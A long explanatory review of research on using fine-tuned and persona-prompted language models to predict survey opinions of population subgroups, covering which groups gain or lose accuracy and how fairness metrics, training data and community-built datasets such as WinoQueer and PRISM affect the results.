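When predicting how new people will answer questions already in the training data, a language model does barely better than XGBoost. It does much better than XGBoost when it can use a person's other answers, but so does the small network, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. For a new question, XGBoost has no answers to learn from, and even the small network needs a language model to represent the question's wording. SubPOP was built for predicting answers to new questions.

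Survey researchers can also use predictions without trusting them. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), Wei and Zhu predict answers for everyone in a very large file, such as census data, and use a real survey to correct the average error:

estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

The correction removes any consistent bias, so a poor predictor can still make the estimate more precise. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in the answers, a survey of n people becomes about as precise as one of n / (1 − R²) people. With an R² of 0.10, a survey of 1,000 people is about as precise as one of 1,111. Across 83 questions on opinions and health, ordinary predictive models gave gains of about 7% to 12%, and language models simulating respondents gave smaller ones.

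### Better predictions and better service

SubPOP trains a model only to put the right probability on the letters A, B and C, and this does not necessarily change how the model replies to a member of the group who asks for help. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters on the American public's answers to OpinionQA. On new questions, the model's distance from human answers was 0.13, compared with an average of 0.22 before training. But Jo found no discernible change in the model's replies to eight ordinary prompts, generating 100 replies to each. The prompts included requests for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. The fine-tuned model also did worse on most subjects in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

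Jo brought the average distance to 0.17 without fine-tuning, by choosing one temperature for all the questions. That was more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so much of what fine-tuning teaches an assistant in this setting may be to spread its probability more evenly. Jo judged the replies informally and used a tiny model, and a larger one might behave differently. Suh and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so SubPOP provides no evidence either way.

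The published version of the paper also warns that a model trained on human opinions doesn't necessarily share human values, and that indiscriminately minimising the distance between the model's answers and people's survey answers could cause severe harm.

More accurate predictions can harm the people they describe. Holtdirk and colleagues note that a campaign could use predicted votes to discourage people in certain groups from voting, or pass off synthetic responses as real public opinion.

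## Which subgroups gain from fine-tuning (Singapore and a three-country study)

SubPOP's gains varied between subgroups, and two studies from 2026 examined who benefits from fine-tuning in more detail. In the Singapore study, every subgroup gained, but the worst-served groups often didn't gain the most. In the three-country study, training a model on Americans' answers made its predictions for Chinese people much worse.

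### Testing on new combinations of traits

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, chose Singapore because its population is mixed. Most residents are of Chinese descent, but there are substantial Malay and Indian minorities, and no single religion dominates. The team used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey.

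The researchers grouped the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, one or two traits at a time, and kept the 98 subgroups with at least 30 members. They prompted a model to respond as a typical Singaporean from one subgroup, and counted its answer as correct if it matched the subgroup's most common answer.

To find out how much the subgroups disagree, the team calculated a Modal Diversity Score for each question:

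score = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂(min(S, C))

Here p(m) is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is m, S is the number of subgroups and C is the number of options. For example, one question with four options asks how worried people are about a war. Among 12 subgroups defined by sex and age, the four groups of women aged 35 or over most often answered "very much", and the other eight groups most often answered "not much". The score is 0.918 / 2, or about 0.46. The score is zero when all the subgroups have the same most common answer, as they did for 49 of the 214 questions. Questions about religious values divided the subgroups most.

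The training data covered 50 subgroups, defined by a single trait or by sex and one other trait. The test used 48 subgroups with new combinations of traits, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 25 to 34. The team used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on the new subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1, which received the same prompts but no fine-tuning, scored 57.4%. Sailor2, which was built for Southeast Asian languages, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini improved only from 42.7% to 45.6%.

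This was an easier test than SubPOP's because training and testing used the same questions. The fine-tuned models could have learned the usual Singaporean answer to each question, an opportunity GPT-4.1 did not have. Some of the new subgroups also had nearly the same members as subgroups in the training data. For example, 227 of the 236 Malays in the survey are Muslim, so the test subgroup "Malay Muslim" is almost identical to the training subgroup "Malay". Always giving the country's most common answer would have been a useful baseline.

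The improvement was much smaller when the models explained their views in their own words. Another model, Mistral Small, compared each reply with GPT-4.1's. The open models won 30.0% of comparisons on how well the reply matched the subgroup's values before fine-tuning and 32.2% after, with ties counting as half. Their win rate on overall quality rose from 23.6% to 24.7%. Several of the changes for individual models were not statistically significant.

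Mistral Small agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another, but it could be lenient. One survey question was whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. Buddhist women most often answered that it definitely should not. GPT-4.1 and a Llama model both replied that it probably should, and Mistral Small rated both replies as reasonably good matches for the survey answer.

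### Who gained in Singapore

The figures below are averages over the seven open models. They cover subgroups defined by a single trait, which were all in the training data.

| Subgroup | Respondents | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,549 | 44.1% | 66.6% |
| Malay | 236 | 41.1% | 60.9% |
| South Asian | 190 | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Buddhist | 525 | 43.4% | 62.8% |
| No religion | 472 | 46.9% | 65.3% |
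| Protestant | 347 | 50.7% | 66.7% |
| Muslim | 275 | 45.1% | 62.6% |
| Other religion | 154 | 42.7% | 61.5% |
| Roman Catholic | 126 | 47.4% | 66.2% |
| Hindu | 111 | 45.9% | 66.3% |
| Aged 16–24 | 160 | 47.5% | 65.2% |
| Aged 25–34 | 355 | 46.6% | 66.3% |
| Aged 35–44 | 374 | 43.3% | 62.8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 362 | 45.1% | 61.5% |
| Women | 1,088 | 44.5% | 63.8% |
| Men | 924 | 44.8% | 65.8% |

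Among the three ethnic groups, accuracy was lowest for Malays before training and also improved least for them. The gap between Malays and Chinese Singaporeans grew from 3.0 to 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy for men and women started almost level and ended two points apart. It improved less for people aged 65 or over than for any other age group, and they went from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Differences between religious groups narrowed, however. Accuracy improved most for Hindus and least for Protestants, but it was still highest for Protestants.

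Low accuracy before training did not reliably predict how much a group would gain. Among the subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy before training (39.7%) and the smallest gain (15.5 points). Malays aged 25 to 34 also started low but gained 20.7 points, and no subgroup gained more.

Tan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that fine-tuning strengthens biases already in the models, because groups whose values fit those biases are easier to learn. Alternatively, the models may have partly learned the country's usual answers, which would help groups close to the national average more than others.

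Fine-tuning may also help disadvantaged groups most. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned survey models narrowed the gaps for people aged 76 or over, rural residents and people with low incomes. But the study compared these models with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from fine-tuning.

### How a gap can narrow and widen at once

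A near miss lowers accuracy as much as any other wrong answer, so Tan and colleagues also measured the normalised error, the distance between the model's answer and the correct one divided by the length of the scale. Answering 4 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 is an error of 1/9, or 0.11. On the new subgroups, the average error fell from 0.269 to 0.173.

To compare subgroups, the team used the normalised range:

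normalised range = (highest score − lowest score) / highest score

It fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning made the models fairer, but rose from 0.280 to 0.336 for error, which suggests the opposite. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which takes every subgroup into account, also fell for accuracy, from 0.078 to 0.054, and rose for error, from 0.094 to 0.116. The team concludes that fine-tuning widens disparities on measures that account for distance.

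Much of this disagreement comes from the division, because higher accuracy makes the denominator larger and lower error makes it smaller. The effect is clear in the seven models' averages for the 13 test subgroups defined by age and ethnicity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest accuracy | 48.9% and 38.1% | 67.7% and 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Normalised range of accuracy | 0.22 | 0.18 |
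| Highest and lowest error | 0.313 and 0.232 | 0.215 and 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Normalised range of error | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The plain difference in accuracy grew while its normalised range fell, and the plain difference in error shrank while its normalised range rose. The difference in error also shrank in the other two sets of test subgroups. Fine-tuning therefore widens the gap in error only in relative terms. The error of the worst-served subgroups is closer to that of the best-served ones than before, but it is a larger multiple of it. The evidence of a wider gap is stronger for Malay and Chinese Singaporeans as whole groups, since the gap grew in both accuracy and error, whether or not it was normalised.

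The normalised range also depends only on the two most extreme subgroups, and which subgroups those are can change. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) describes a case in multilingual toxicity detection where better prompts improved the results for Amharic. The worst-group score did not reflect this because a different language had become the lowest-scoring one. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start. Among the age and ethnicity subgroups in Singapore, that group was Malays aged 35 to 44, whose accuracy rose by 18.8 points, the seventh-largest gain of the 13.

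### Training only on the worst-served personas

If balanced training leaves the worst-served groups behind, a developer could train on those groups alone. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with World Values Survey data from China, Slovakia and the United States. They combined country, sex, age and education into 63 personas. Each model answered one question 100 times as each persona: how important is God in your life, on a scale from 1 to 10? They measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real group's, scaled from 0 to 1.

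The three models came from the United States (Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters), Poland (Bielik, 11 billion) and China (Qwen3, 4 billion). The survey data had no Polish respondents, so the study used data from Slovakia instead.

| Average distance before fine-tuning | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Bielik (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
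| Qwen (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home country, and Qwen's match with Chinese people was the worst in the study. Czolgowski and Iyasele think China was easy for the other two models to match because 52% of its respondents chose 1, so a model could score well by concentrating its answers. That works only if the answers are at the low end. A model that answered 7 as every persona would be at a distance of about 0.47 from Chinese respondents, whose average answer was 2.8. Gemma and Bielik must therefore have adjusted their answers somewhat for the Chinese personas.

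Bielik's five worst-served personas were all Americans aged 18 to 64. One was men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. In the survey, 37% of this group chose 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned Bielik with LoRA on the five groups' most common answers to 236 other questions, none of them about religion. This gave 1,180 examples, and training took under 14 minutes on one GPU. The distance fell for all five personas, by an average of 16.8%.

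The average change for the other 58 personas was small and not statistically significant, but results varied widely by country. The distance rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese personas, with 20 of the 23 getting worse, and fell by 10.4% for Slovak ones. Of the 12 remaining American personas, half improved and half got worse. Bielik's five worst-served personas were now all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. The highest distance among the worst five rose from 0.365 to 0.439. Although the training helped the personas it targeted, the average distance across all 63 rose by about 0.013, making the model slightly less accurate overall.

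Qwen was trained on 1,003 answers from the five personas it served worst, all of them Chinese. After training, its answers were further from those of four of the five and from those of most other Chinese personas. Its answers about God moved up the scale instead of down. Qwen is smaller than Bielik, had fewer training examples and started further from its targets, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

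### Why helping one group can cost another

All the personas share one set of weights. Bielik could have learned to change its answers only when the prompt described an American. But its training data described only Americans, so the training loss did not penalise it for changing its answers for everyone. The Singapore training data included every ethnic group, so an update that worsened the answers for Malays would have increased the loss. This may be why no Singaporean subgroup lost accuracy on average.

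A general shift towards higher answers would also explain why Slovaks gained, because their average answer to the question about God was 6.4, close to the Americans' 6.7. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in the Arab world, where data from one country often improved a model's accuracy on others, and culturally similar countries tended to benefit more.

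Bielik may have learned something about Americans' values that carries over to religion, or it may only have become more likely to choose high numbers. Testing it on one question can't distinguish between these explanations. The harm to Chinese personas might also be much smaller on a question that Chinese and American people answer alike.

### The small samples behind the targets

The Singapore team required at least 30 respondents per subgroup, and a few test subgroups barely met this minimum. Suppose 40% of a subgroup choose the most common answer and 30% choose the next. With 31 respondents, the standard error of that ten-point lead is about 15 points, so another sample could easily produce a different "correct" answer. With the 1,549 Chinese respondents, the standard error is about 2 points.

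Tan and colleagues checked whether smaller subgroups had narrower leads and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.007). This is only partly reassuring, because a lead of the same size is much less certain in a small sample, and noisy targets can make small minorities look worse served than they are. The team acknowledges that using only the most common answer also leaves out everyone in the subgroup who disagrees with it.

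Czolgowski and Iyasele included groups as small as ten people, even though their scale has ten points. For the smallest groups, the 95% confidence interval for the distance was about 0.30 wide, almost as large as many of the distances themselves, so they chose the worst-served personas by the lower end of this interval. This avoids training on a group that looks badly served only by chance, but it can also overlook a small group that really is badly served.

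### Which remedies have been tested

Tan and colleagues suggest giving disadvantaged subgroups more training examples or adding a penalty for disparities, but they tested neither. Weighting small subgroups more heavily would not have changed the training, because every subgroup had 214 examples. The weights would have to depend on how badly the model does for each subgroup.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, tested a method that does this. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while theirs minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

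minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of loss(g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.3, a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 57% and 43%, so the worse-served group has more influence on the next update.

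The team applied this method to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It served the worst-off country better than the same training without the changing weights, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. In simulations with two equally large groups, weighting by size had no effect, but this method still reduced the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues warn that it can lower average performance and offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. Nobody appears to have tried it on subgroups as narrow as those in Singapore.

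Separate adapters give each group its own small set of trained weights, so training for one group doesn't change the model for another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, trained one LoRA adapter for each culture and had the model choose between them based on the text. They tested this on tasks such as detecting offensive Arabic posts, not on opinions. Training on five cultures together gave lower scores than separate training for four of the five when they used plain survey data, but higher scores for three when they used CultureLLM's expanded version of the data.

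Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, tested a related design on World Values Survey answers. The design uses eight adapters and chooses two for each input, based on the question and the person's traits. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance from human answers was 0.188, compared with 0.270 for one shared LoRA adapter. The distance rose only to 0.197 when the choice of adapters ignored the person's traits, so keeping groups apart can't explain most of the improvement. Sun and colleagues report results by world region but don't give the shared adapter's results for the same regions, so we can't tell whether the worst-served region gained most. A deployer would need to know users' traits to use this system, and many users may not want to share them.

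Czolgowski and Iyasele propose a penalty for making predictions worse for groups outside the training data, but leave testing it to future work. The closest test is in image generation, where *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) reduced interference between cultures by penalising changes in a model's internal activations on examples from other cultures during fine-tuning.

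## Differences within a population after fine-tuning (two tests from 2026)

In Singapore, fine-tuning brought models closer to every subgroup, but part of that improvement may have come from learning the country's usual answers. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models also learn how groups differ. One compared groups' answers to a single question, and the other looked at which opinions go together across many questions.

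### How a correct national average can hide errors

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size. Religion is important to 40% of people in cities, 50% in towns and 90% in villages, so the national figure is 60%. A model could also get the national figure right by predicting 60% for every group, or by swapping the figures for towns and villages.

*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) scores a model from 0 to 1 on each of three properties to catch such errors.

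- Accuracy is the average Wasserstein similarity between the model's answers and each group's real answers.
- Adaptability measures whether the groups differ by the right amount. The team calculates the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups, takes the median for the survey and for the model, and divides the smaller median by the larger. Halving the real differences and doubling them both give 0.5.
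- Structure measures whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the survey's list of distances and the model's, with negative values counted as zero.

The overall score is the geometric mean:

score = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

A model with an accuracy of 0.83, an adaptability of 0.7 and a structure of 0.06 scores (0.83 × 0.7 × 0.06)^(1/3), or about 0.33. The ordinary average would be 0.53. The geometric mean is lower because a high accuracy can't make up for a structure near zero.

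All four models below give the correct national figure of 60% in the invented country.

| | Cities | Towns | Villages | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 40% | 50% | 90% | | | | |
| Same answer for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Towns and villages swapped | 40% | 90% | 50% | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences halved | 50% | 55% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
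| Differences reversed | 80% | 70% | 30% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. Structure compares the sizes of the gaps but ignores their direction, so a model that makes villagers the least religious group still gets a perfect structure score. The mistake lowers only accuracy, and the model still scores higher overall than one that has the groups in the right order. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model represents a population well. A score near zero is more informative, because it means that at least one of the three properties is almost absent.

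### Machine bias and the 164 tests

The survey data and prompts came from *Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025), in which models answered four World Values Survey questions about happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. The prompts described people from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States by their age, sex, education, employment and marital status. Combining these traits with country and survey year gave up to 687 narrow groups.

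The models' answers varied far less between groups than people's did. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey and 0.033 in the answers of one model, Mixtral. A group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the model's errors. The average answer was also wrong, and its error changed unpredictably from topic to topic. Boelaert and colleagues call this combination machine bias.

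Machine bias offers another explanation for why a model seems to favour some groups. If a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, the groups that happen to hold that opinion will look well represented, and those groups may differ from topic to topic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made a similar argument about base models that spread their answers evenly.

Da Silva and colleagues reproduced these results and then tested newer models: six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning, and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They read the answers either from the probabilities of the answer options or from sampled replies. Together with the older Mixtral results, this gave 164 combinations of model, question and method.

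The median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been at least as accurate as the model in 157 of them. No model could have done this, since it requires knowing the survey result, but the comparison shows that an accuracy of 0.83 is possible without knowing how groups differ.

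Making a model respond more strongly to the persona would not necessarily help. In 43 of the 52 combinations involving the newer models as released, the model understated the differences between groups. It exaggerated them in the other nine, but only one of those had a structure above 0.1, so in the other eight the model mostly exaggerated differences between the wrong groups.

Sampling error in the survey probably explains part of the low structure score. The 687 groups contain 26,981 respondents, an average of 39 each. If 39 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard error is 8 percentage points, and for the difference between two such groups it is 11. A second survey of the same groups would therefore produce a somewhat different pattern of gaps and also score below 1. The study doesn't estimate how far below, so it is hard to tell how bad 0.06 is.

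But noise can't explain all of it. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall, which is possible only with a structure of at least 0.38. An old GPT-3 model scored zero on the same question. Terra also did better than GPT-3 on happiness and trust but slightly worse on political position, where Terra scored 0.27. Newer models may be learning more about how groups differ, but one commercial model and four questions are weak evidence for a trend.

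### Making training data from 50 survey questions (CultureLLM)

For the fine-tuning test, the team used a popular and very cheap method from *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024). *CultureLLM* started with 50 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, migration and security, and used the survey's results to give each question one correct answer per culture. For example, the Arabic model should strongly agree that men make better political leaders than women, and the English one should disagree.

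Fifty examples are too few, so GPT-4 rewrote each question in several ways and suggested synonyms for some words. Each version kept the original answer, and a filter removed versions whose meaning had drifted too far. One of the paper's own examples still changes the goal of making one's parents proud to bringing them "vanity". But 50 people who compared a sample of the rewritten questions with the originals rated their similarity 4.6 out of 5.

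Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, at about $6 each. They defined a culture by its main language, so Jordan and Iraq together represented Arabic culture. The fine-tuned models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, mostly at classifying texts in the culture's language as, for example, offensive, hateful or spam. Adding 500 rewritten questions worked better than adding 1,000.

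These tests don't show whether a model has learned a culture's values, because it might simply have become better at classifying text. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found signs of this when they repeated the training on newer models and ten cultures. For a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters, training reduced the share of unusable replies from 20% to 15% and raised the average score on detecting offensive text from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100. The instruction-tuned version also gave fewer unusable replies, but its score fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

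They then tested each culture's model on the other cultures' texts. If the Korean model has learned something specific to Korea, it should be the best of the ten on Korean texts. The team divided each model's score on its own culture by the best score among the ten models on that culture, and averaged the results. The average was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama, so a culture's own model scored about a quarter below the best one on average. For Qwen it was 0.92. But ten identical models would score 1, so a high value doesn't prove that the models are culturally distinct.

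Adding short stories about everyday social norms to the survey data raised Llama's result to 0.89 and improved Gemma's and Qwen's much less. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the models more distinct. Their results support this for the stories but not for Wikipedia articles. When they added both stories and articles, the result was unchanged for Llama and lower for the other two models.

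### Training for Germany and Mexico

Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned their six open models with CultureLLM's method, once on German answers and once on Mexican ones. None of the four test questions was in the training data. They compared how closely each fine-tuned model and its original version matched groups within the target country. They also measured the match to the country's centre, which is the average of its groups' answers.

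| Effect of fine-tuning within the target country | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the match to the country's centre | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Median adaptability, before and after | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.62 and 0.42 |
| Average change in structure | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Average change in the overall score | −0.021 | −0.010 |

For Mexico, fine-tuning moved the models closer to the country's average answer but made them no better at representing the groups within it. For Germany, training on German answers moved the models further from the German average.

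The small declines in the overall score are better read as a lack of improvement than as harm. Resampling a model's replies could move the score for a single comparison in Mexico by about 0.1 by chance alone. The effects also varied a lot. The overall score rose in 18 of the 48 comparisons within each country, and the largest Gemma model gained 0.37 on happiness in Germany.

The fall in adaptability is easier to explain. CultureLLM's training examples name a country but no group within it, and each question has a single correct answer. The model is therefore trained to give the same answer for young and old, employed and retired people, and the method cannot teach it that Mexicans disagree with one another.

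Training on whole answer distributions might avoid this problem. The team tried two such methods on the smallest Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters. One used the distribution of answers in each of 46 countries and raised the median overall score from 0.26 to 0.33. However, its training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries, and the score rose in only three of eight tests.

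The other method, SubPOP's, lowered the median score to 0.17, even though it used the only training data that described groups within a country. SubPOP covers only Americans, while the test compares groups from five countries and defines them by several traits at once. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that SubPOP helps a model predict how American subgroups differ. But a deployer in Mexico shouldn't expect American data to teach a model how Mexicans differ from one another.

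### Whether opinions go together as they do among people

A model could describe every group correctly on each question separately and still combine opinions in ways that people don't. In a real population, groups that value family more may also respect authority more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten subgroups, such as women, Germans and conservatives.

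Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on text supposedly written by members of each group. Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (*OpinionGPT*, 2023) built the original from 13 Reddit forums with names like AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group should answer. They took the highest-voted answers, usually 10,000 to 20,000 per forum, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 11 groups. The original used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues tested a version built on Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, and gave the persona prompts to Phi-3-mini itself.

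On single questions, fine-tuning came closer to people's answers than persona prompts did for eight of the ten subgroups. The average distance was 0.198 with fine-tuning and 0.219 with persona prompts. Persona prompts made members of a group agree too much. Across all ten subgroups, the model's usable answers to a question were all the same in 98 cases with persona prompts, compared with 25 for OpinionGPT, the fine-tuned model. But OpinionGPT often made members disagree more than real people do.

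To measure the links between opinions, the team calculated each subgroup's average answer to every question that had an ordered scale. For each pair of these questions, they calculated the correlation between the two averages across the ten subgroups. This gave about 15,000 correlations for people and the same number for each method. They then scored how well each method's correlations matched the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

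| | Links between questions | Links between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers, randomly scrambled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompts matched the overall pattern of correlations slightly better than fine-tuning did, but both were far closer to scrambled answers than to people's answers. When the team instead measured how far each correlation was from its human value, OpinionGPT was slightly closer for correlations between questions, and persona prompts were slightly closer for correlations between topics.

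Williams and colleagues suggest that adapters trained separately for each group may diverge, while a prompted model uses the same weights for every group. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because each correlation is calculated from only ten points. If one adapter tends to choose high numbers whatever the question, it can create false correlations between thousands of pairs of questions.

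The method also doesn't measure how an individual's answers to different questions are related, because the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one. A correlation between groups' averages can differ from the correlation among individuals, so studying how people combine their opinions would require a different test.

### How far the two tests can be trusted

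Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the people who post in a Reddit forum don't represent the whole group, and that their other traits affect the training. For example, when they asked about gun laws, the adapter for women replied as an Australian. Choosing the answers with the most votes also favours the forum's most popular opinion, so dissenting members probably have little influence on the model.

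The groups in the survey don't quite match the forums either. The adapter for liberals learned from a forum that uses "liberal" in a largely American sense, but the team compared it with people around the world who placed themselves on the left. The adapter for the Middle East learned from people writing in English. OpinionGPT matched the Middle East and older people less well than most other groups, and Williams and colleagues suspect that Reddit has too little text from them. OpinionGPT's failures are therefore weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general than against fine-tuning on forum posts.

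Phi-3-mini is also a weak model, and reversing the order of the options moved its average answers by about a fifth of the scale. The team reversed the order for half of the samples to balance this out, but a model this sensitive to order may have little stable opinion to measure. Nobody has repeated the test with a leading model from late 2026.

The Population Fidelity study used larger and newer models and real survey data for training, but it had only four test questions and used English throughout, even for Mexico and Germany. Neither study fine-tuned a model on answers from the same narrow groups it was tested on, which would be the fairest test of whether training can teach differences within a population.

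### Which uses depend on these differences

How much these failures matter depends on the purpose. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, point out that a researcher piloting a study may only need to know the direction of an effect. A researcher choosing a sample size also needs to know the size of the effect and how much people vary. Replacing human respondents altogether requires everything to be right, including the relationships between answers.

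Without fine-tuning, 37 models answered a 68-question survey about work based on the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models generally got the direction of relationships right. On an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people in the profiles scored 0.89.

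The models' answers also produced findings that weren't true of the employees. The researchers tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four of them were statistically significant in the models' answers. A researcher relying on the simulated answers could therefore have published relationships that don't exist.

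A company that wants one default tone or policy for the Mexican market may need only the national average, so CultureLLM's small improvement there could be useful. The average won't help a company that wants to know whether older customers would object to something that younger ones like. Even a model that matches the country well overall could be wrong about which group would object.

Some uses of language models in surveys are safe but bring little benefit. Wei and Zhu's correction removes the error from a wrong national average, but its benefit depends on how well the model predicts differences between people's answers. If the model gives the same prediction for everyone, R² is zero and the method has no benefit.

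## Training data made with the people concerned (WinoQueer, Community Alignment and language projects)

CultureLLM was trained on survey answers and OpinionGPT on Reddit answers, which people had given for other purposes. Nobody had asked those people what models get wrong about them or which model answers they would prefer. Other projects involve the people concerned earlier, as judges of harm, raters of answers or owners of the data.

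### Naming the harms and training against them

For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them personally. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, community chat groups and social media. They sorted the answers, drew 182 statements from them, and combined these with names, pronouns and nine identities to make 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

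WinoQueer scores each sentence in a pair by adding up the log probabilities a model gives to the words that both sentences share. Leaving out the identity word stops a rare word such as "pansexual" from lowering a sentence's total. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about LGBTQ+ people gets the higher total, so 50 means no preference. All 20 models in the study scored above 50, and on average they favoured the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people in 66.5% of pairs.

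The researchers then fine-tuned 16 of the models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on two collections of about 4.1 million sentences each. One contained American news articles about LGBTQ+ issues, and the other tweets. In *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier version of the project, they had predicted that text written by the LGBTQ+ community would work better than news about it.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
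|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The average score after training on tweets is close to the ideal of 50 partly because eight models scored above 50 and eight below it, and these differences offset each other. A model below 50 attaches the stereotypes more often to straight and cisgender people, and Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what such a score means in practice. Measured by distance from 50, the advantage of tweets over news falls from 7.7 points to 1.7, and tweets gave the better result for 10 of the 16 models.

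It is also unclear whether the tweets had that advantage because of who wrote them. The team found them by searching for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, which people of any identity can use. Many of the hashtags came from campaigns against anti-trans laws. News coverage of those laws probably also quotes people who support them, so the tweets may have worked better because they were more sympathetic. Supportive tweets by straight people would have been a useful comparison.

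Fine-tuning reduced stereotypes most for LGBTQ+ people as a whole and much less for nonbinary and asexual people, although the models' highest average bias score before fine-tuning (75.9) was for asexual people. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the training text by identity and balancing it. The survey had too few older, Black, Hispanic and Native American respondents and very few from the Global South.

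The scoring method works less well for models such as GPT-2, which predict each word from the words before it. Words before the identity word have the same probability in both versions, so only later words can make a difference. In one template, "I don't like [name] because they are [identity]", little more than the full stop is left to compare. The test also measures only how much probability a model assigns to sentences, so a chatbot could score well and still treat LGBTQ+ users badly.

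### Letting people rate the answers (PRISM)

WinoQueer's respondents described harms but did not judge any model's replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset links each rating to a profile of the participant, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom.

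The choice of raters changed which models did well. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Rankings also varied between random samples of 100 people, and any of the top ten models had a fair chance of coming first.

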